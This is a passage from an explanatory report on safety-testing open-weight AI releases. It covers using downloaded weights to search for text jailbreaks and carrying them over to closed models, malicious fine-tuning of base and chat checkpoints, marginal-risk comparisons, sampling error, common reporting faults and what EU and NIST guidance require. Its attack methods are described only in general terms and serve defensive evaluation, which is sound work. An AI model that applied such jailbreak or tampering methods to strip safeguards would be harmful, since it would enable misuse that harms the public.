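A customer of such a business can send it only text, but can also download the same weights and use them to search for wording that gets past the refusals. Wording that works on the downloaded copy will probably work on the business's copy too, unless the business has added its own filters. The testers should therefore use full access to the weights when they look for jailbreaks, but count only the jailbreaks that consist of text. Changing the weights or internal activations of the downloaded copy doesn't affect the business's copy, so a success rate that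 combines tampering with text jailbreaks would overstate the business's risk.

The report should also give attack success rates over several attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found, from developers' own figures for major models, that attackers with ten attempts can still carry out prompt injections about half the time. If the attempts were independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten would mean a chance of 1 − 0.5^0.1, or just under 7%, on each. A developer who published only the 7% would make the model look much safer than it is against attackers who can try again.

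Jailbreaks that work on an open model may also work on closed ones. Bengio and colleagues point out that such flaws are harder to find by running closed models alone, because their providers control and monitor use. A developer with both kinds of model should try the jailbreaks it found in the open one on the closed one before publishing any weights. It should also send the closed model the same harmful requests in plain wording, and calculate

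added success = success rate with jailbreaks − success rate with plain wording.

If the closed model complied with 2% of the plain requests and 14% of the jailbreaks (invented figures), the jailbreaks would have raised compliance by 12 percentage points. The developer could retrain the closed model or filter its inputs before attackers could search the open weights for jailbreaks. This check is probably most important when the closed and open models share the same base model. A public base model also lets attackers build their own imitation of the closed model and practise attacks on it.

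### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer scores the models in its release from 0 to 100 for one area of harm. After malicious fine-tuning with a fixed budget, the chat model scores 66 and the base model 60. The developer then hardens the chat model, which scores only 20 after the same attack. The best existing open model scores 63 after malicious fine-tuning with the same budget.

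| What the developer publishes | Highest score | Limit of 50 | Limit of 62 | Compared with the existing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model and base model | 66 | Over | Over | +3 |
| Hardened chat model and base model | 60 | Over | Under | −3 |
| Ordinary chat model alone | 66 | Over | Over | +3 |
| Hardened chat model alone | 20 | Under | Under | −43 |
| Base model alone | 60 | Over | Under | −3 |

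Hardening lowers the chat model's score by 46 points. If the developer also publishes the base model, the release's score falls by only 6 points, from 66 to 60. If the developer withholds the base model, the release's score falls to 20, unless an attempt to rebuild the base model from the hardened chat model scores higher.

Whether those 6 points matter depends on the danger threshold. If the threshold is 50, the joint release exceeds it with or without hardening. If it is 62, the joint release exceeds it only without hardening. Hardening can therefore still be useful when the base model is public, even if most of its benefit is lost.

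The last column gives the marginal risk. The ordinary chat model would raise the best score available to attackers by 3 points. The hardened chat model with the base model would leave it unchanged, since attackers could already reach 63 with the existing model. But the existing model is over both limits. A developer with a fixed limit of 50 would refuse to publish the joint release, while one who considered only marginal risk would publish the hardened version. More testing can't settle their disagreement, because it is about what the limit is for.

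The differences in this example are also small enough to be chance. If a test has n independent questions that a model gets right or wrong, a score S has a standard error of roughly

100 × √[(S/100)(1 − S/100) / n].

With 400 questions, a score of 60 has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the true score could be 5 points higher or lower. The test therefore can't reliably distinguish a score of 60 from the limit of 62. It would take about 2,400 questions for that 2-point gap to equal two standard errors. The 3-point difference between the ordinary chat model and the existing model is also uncertain, but comparing the two models question by question would give a more precise estimate.

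A developer can address this by setting a safety margin in advance. A margin of 5 points lowers the working limit from 62 to 57, so the joint release, at 60, fails despite the hardening. The developer would then have to withhold the base model, reduce its hazardous knowledge, or run a larger test to justify a smaller margin.

### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign in the test report | Effect in the example |
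|---|---|---|
| Testing only the chat model | The download page lists a base model, but the results don't | A score of 20 for a release that reaches 60 |
| Scoring the base model by refusals | A refusal rate with no score for the answers | No estimate of the base model's 60 |
| Giving rivals weaker elicitation | Testers attacked the new model but ran the rivals as released | If the rival scores only 45, a marginal risk of −3 looks like +15 |
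| Stopping the attack too early | The score is still rising at the largest budget | A score of 51 where more training gives 60 |
| Testing after the decision to release | The tests came after the announcement, or the limit came after the results | Any score leads to release |

Very few developers report enough for a reader to check for the first error. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Only the gpt-oss documentation included any tampering tests. OpenAI published no base model for gpt-oss, so none of the ten developers reported a tampering test for a release that included a base model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

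Weak elicitation of rival models makes a release look riskier by comparison, so the developer has a reason to correct it. Weak elicitation of the developer's own model makes the release look safer, and a developer under pressure to publish has less reason to look for it. Readers should compare how many attacks, training runs and tools each model got. For instance, if the new model had one fine-tuning run and the rival's result was the best of 40, the comparison favours the release.

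Plotting score against spending is the easiest way to see that testing stopped too early. Suppose the base model in the example scored 42 with an attack costing $1,000, 51 at $10,000 and 60 at $100,000. Each tenfold increase in spending added 9 points, with no sign of levelling off. If that trend continued, the score would pass 62 at about $167,000. A developer worried about an attacker with $1 million would have no reason to treat 60 as the worst case.

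Testers often can't spend as much as the attacker they have in mind, and they should allow for the difference when they interpret the results, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers. A score that stays flat as the attack trains for longer doesn't prove the model is safe, because poor training settings can also hold the score down. Trying a second kind of attack is a better check than running the first one for longer.

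Tests can inform a decision only if a bad result could still stop the release. OpenAI met this condition when it delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, credit OpenAI for the delay but object that it judged the model by its own standards, without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. Outside reviewers examined OpenAI's method but had no say in whether it published the model, so the objection about oversight largely holds. A developer can answer part of that objection by naming in advance who has the authority to stop the release and which scores would make them do so.

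### What official and expert texts ask for

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most detailed of these texts. Its chapter on safety and security applies to developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on such models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

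Developers who sign the code commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. Their safety measures must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. They must also set measurable risk levels with a safety margin, partly in case their tests missed some of what the model can do. Testers must also match the abilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which lists fine-tuning among the possible methods.

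The code's measures on assessment and reporting refer to "model versions" and don't mention base models. Signatories must describe each version they will make available, explain how the risks differ, and compare test scores across versions. After release, they must give outside evaluators access to the most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safety measures. A published base model fits the ordinary meaning of "version", so a tester can reasonably argue that these duties cover it, though a developer could argue that its base model is a separate product.

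Some of the code's remedies also suit closed models better. If a risk turns out to be unacceptable, a signatory may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but it can't recall open weights. Delaying publication of the weights, which the code lists as an example of a safety measure, is far more useful for an open release.

The guide from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, comes closest to naming the base model. It advises developers to test during training, after training and once the model is part of a product. It recommends fine-tuning the model to get the highest score, and considering attackers with every level of access, up to the weights. It also suggests letting experts try intermediate checkpoints to help predict what the finished model can do. A base model is one such checkpoint, so a developer who followed this advice would probably test it.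 But the guide treats these tests mainly as a way to predict the final model's abilities, and doesn't recommend a separate worst-case score for a checkpoint the developer plans to publish.

The guide is voluntary, and this report describes its second public draft, on which NIST took comments until 15 March 2025. The draft also advises developers to judge misuse risk relative to the models and other tools that attackers already have, which supports reporting marginal risk.

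Researchers who have written about open-weight models agree on the need for tampering tests but are less specific. Bengio and colleagues conclude in their 2026 report that, before releasing such models, developers should run the usual tests for closed models and additional ones, because people can fine-tune the weights. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up a list of research priorities. They also called for tests of worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm, and noted that such tests are still uncommon. Neither text's section on open-weight models specifies which checkpoints to test.

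Casper and colleagues discuss tampering tests at greater length but don't specify this either. They note that the field has no standard procedure and that researchers measure the effort of an attack in different units, including tokens, training steps and compute. They warn that without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose. A joint release makes this easier, because a developer can report an impressive result for the hardened chat model and leave out the base model.

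None of these five texts includes an explicit instruction to test every checkpoint a developer publishes. They were probably written with one finished model in mind, which an attacker then modifies. Anyone who commissions a test can make up for this by asking for a separate worst-case score for each file on the download page.

### What to put in the report

The main result should fit in one sentence that gives the budget, the score, the checkpoint and the limit. For the invented release with a hardened chat model, that sentence would be "With $100,000, our testers reached 60 on the base model and 20 on the chat model, against a limit of 62 that we set before testing." Readers can see that the base model's score determines whether the release stays within the limit, and that it was 2 points below it.

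The rest of the report should let an outsider judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

| What to report | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every published file, its checksum, and whether testers attacked it | Whether the tests covered the whole release |
| Scores for each checkpoint at each budget | Which one is worse, and whether the curve was still rising |
| The number of attacks and training runs, including failures | Whether a low score came from too little effort |
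| Scores on harmless tasks after each attack | Whether the attack damaged the model |
| The same figures for existing open models | Whether the comparison is fair |
| The limit, the safety margin and the date when the developer set them | Whether the results influenced the limit |

Sample answers are just as important, particularly for a base model, because they show whether it scored low because it didn't know the answer or because it rambled. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must give the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents a developer from picking five harmless ones. Five samples are enough to reveal an obvious fault in the set-up, such as answers that stop halfway, but not to estimate how common a rare failure is. If a model scored badly on 10% of questions, five random samples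 would miss all of them 59% of the time.

Some of this material could help an attacker, so the public version can give budgets, scores and the general type of attack, but leave out the training data, exact settings and dangerous answers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests sharing sensitive details only with suitable recipients, such as national security authorities. Outside reviewers also need these details to judge whether an attack failed because the safeguard was strong or because the attack was weak.

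Signatories to the EU code must also state which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their justification for releasing the model. For open weights, one such condition is a cheaper way to post-train a base model, which would let an attacker with the same budget reach a higher score. Another is a new attack that removes the chat model's hardening. A developer can't withdraw the files when this happens, but it can repeat the tests, publish the new scores, and decide whether to release the next model's base checkpoint.
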